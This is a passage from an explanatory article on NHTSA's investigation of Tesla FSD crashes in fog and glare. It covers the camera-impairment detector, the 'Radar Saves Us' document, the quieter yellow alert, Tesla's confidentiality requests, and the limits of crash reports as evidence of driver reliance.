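In these crashes, FSD did not keep track of the vehicle ahead, and it did not warn the driver in time that its cameras were impaired. The second failure made the first more dangerous, because a driver who knew the cameras were impaired would have had a reason to look for vehicles that FSD had missed.

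Tesla had begun to change the detector before NHTSA opened the case. Tesla reported the fatal crash on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and started developing an update the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented those three, and it gives little reason to think the update would have helped in the other six.

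### The radar document

In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks about "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla gave the agency during the preliminary evaluation. The agency describes the document as particularly relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA asks for the messages, technical reports and test records behind the document, and for an explanation of how it relates to any design changes.

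Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) suggests that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the document's title. NHTSA's description makes the document sound important but doesn't reveal what Tesla concluded.

Radar could keep a patch of fog from impairing all of the car's sensing at once. Krisher notes that nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles add radar and laser sensors to their cameras, to see better in the dark or in poor visibility. A second kind of sensor could also help the detector. If radar picks up a vehicle that the cameras miss, the mismatch is a sign that the cameras may be impaired. A camera-only system has to judge from the images alone whether they are good enough.

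Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in messages quoted by Electrek that cars would be safer without radar. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. He thought ordinary radar added more noise than useful information. This could be true on average and still be wrong in fog, where the cameras provide much less information than usual.

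### A yellow alert without a chime

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in a 2024 update, and whether anyone tested how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

A driver who is looking at the road or at a phone can hear the chime but won't see a yellow message on the screen. Yellow also usually suggests a less urgent problem than red. Sound may make a large difference, since far fewer students crashed in Mishler's simulator when the car beeped before an obstacle.

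Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers could have learned to ignore the red alert and chime if they often came on when the cameras were still working well enough. With any such detector, a lower alert threshold catches more real impairments but also produces more false alarms. NHTSA asks for counts of missed impairments and false alarms. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes made the detector miss more impairments.

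The change can't have contributed to the death in Rimrock, which happened in 2023. NHTSA has not said which version of the alert the cars in the other crashes had, or whether the quieter alert was part of the update that Tesla began developing in June 2024.

### Tesla's response and the state of the case

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12, 2026. A week before the deadline, the company asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, including the one about the radar document. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to September 23. The answer about the yellow alert was still due in August.

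In early December 2026, the engineering analysis still appeared to be open, with no recall and no public answer from Tesla to either question. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes this stage within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. For now, the agency calls the failure to warn drivers an "alleged defect".

Tesla may have answered in private. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla sought confidentiality for all of an earlier response, so no public version exists. Tesla later made similar requests for the material it marked confidential in data on 22 incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and on eight incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). Outsiders therefore know Tesla's account of the crashes mainly through NHTSA's short summaries.

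### Why silence can seem like a good sign

When FSD's detector gives no warning, drivers can't safely take that as a good sign, whereas drivers in the Michigan simulator could, even in fog.

The more reliably a detector warns of impaired cameras, the more the absence of an alert should reassure the driver. Suppose a driver in fog thinks there is a 30% chance that the cameras are impaired, and the detector never gives a false alarm. If the detector catches 90% of impairments in good time, the absence of an alert should lower the driver's estimate to about 4%. If it catches only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. The driver can't tell from the absence of an alert which kind of detector the car has.

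Drivers may not learn much from experience about how well the system works in poor visibility. If the cameras are impaired for ten hours out of every 1,000, a detector that never worked would still correctly give no warning for the other 990. Most of the ten impaired hours would probably pass without a crash too, so a driver could easily conclude that FSD handles fog well when there was nothing in the way.

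NHTSA gives two possible reasons why the drivers did not prevent the nine crashes. They may not have known that their cars had entered conditions in which FSD couldn't reliably detect hazards, or they may not have known that intervening was their job. An earlier and clearer alert would help with the first problem, but it might do less for a driver who thinks the car is responsible for avoiding the crash.

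Tesla's publicity could have contributed to both. In a 2026 letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked whether each implies that FSD can do more than it can. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed these statements would have more reason to feel reassured when the system gave no warning.

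NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) includes an email in which an official told Tesla in May 2024, five months before the investigation opened, that its social media posts conflicted with its instructions to drivers and might encourage people to see FSD as a chauffeur. As an example, he cited a story Tesla had shared about a man who used FSD to reach hospital during a heart attack. Tesla's website stated that the features required active supervision, but the official found other pages and a chat assistant that left this out.

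This explanation is plausible, but the public evidence for it is indirect. NHTSA writes only that drivers "may have been unaware", and its summaries don't describe what any of the nine saw or believed. Some may have noticed the fog and decided to carry on, and others may not have been looking. Newsday reports that in a separate investigation of traffic violations by FSD, regulators said many drivers had described the car behaving erratically without warning. Drivers who have just crashed also have a motive to blame the car.

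### What crash reports can't show about reliance

NHTSA counts a crash in this investigation only if visibility was poor and FSD was on during the crash or at some point in the 15 seconds before it. All nine drivers had therefore been using FSD in poor visibility. The list would look much the same whether fog makes drivers in general use FSD more or less.

Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose drivers of these cars use FSD for 30% of their miles in clear weather and drive 20 million miles a year in fog. Three quite different patterns could produce the same number of crashes:

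| What drivers do in fog | Share of foggy miles with FSD on | Foggy miles with FSD on | Crashes per million of those miles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use FSD less | 15% | 3 million | 5 | 15 |
| Use it as much as usual | 30% | 6 million | 2.5 | 15 |
| Use it more | 60% | 12 million | 1.25 | 15 |

An investigator can't tell these patterns apart from the 15 crashes alone, without knowing how many miles people drive in fog with and without FSD. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not include those figures.

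Crash reports are also poor evidence of how closely drivers watch the road. If FSD fails to detect a stopped vehicle in front of 100 drivers and 95 of them brake in time, NHTSA will receive crash reports only for the other five. Those five may all have been looking away, even though nearly all of the 100 were paying attention. The reports are just as misleading about how often the detector works, because when an early alert leads the driver to take over, there is usually no crash to report.

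The reports also don't give the rate at which people crash when driving by hand in the same glare, fog or dust. That rate is the baseline for judging whether the nine drivers relied on FSD too much.

The count of nine is probably also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, describes numerous crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

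The missing crashes may disproportionately be ones in which the detector failed. If a company searched its records for crashes in which the car had detected poor visibility, it would leave those out. The 2024 request covered poor visibility that the car had detected or a customer had alleged. In 2026, NHTSA added poor visibility that someone identified after the crash, which should help find the cases the detector missed.

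Researchers outside the agency have even less information. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records. Knowing that one of Tesla's systems was on during a fatal crash is not enough to tell whether the driver could see the road or was watching it.

Records of ordinary drives would be much more useful than a longer list of crashes. A researcher could compare the same drivers in and out of fog by how often they switched FSD off, how long they looked away from the road and how quickly they took over. The researcher would have to identify the fog from weather stations or recorded video, because relying on the detector's own alerts would leave out foggy drives on which it gave none.
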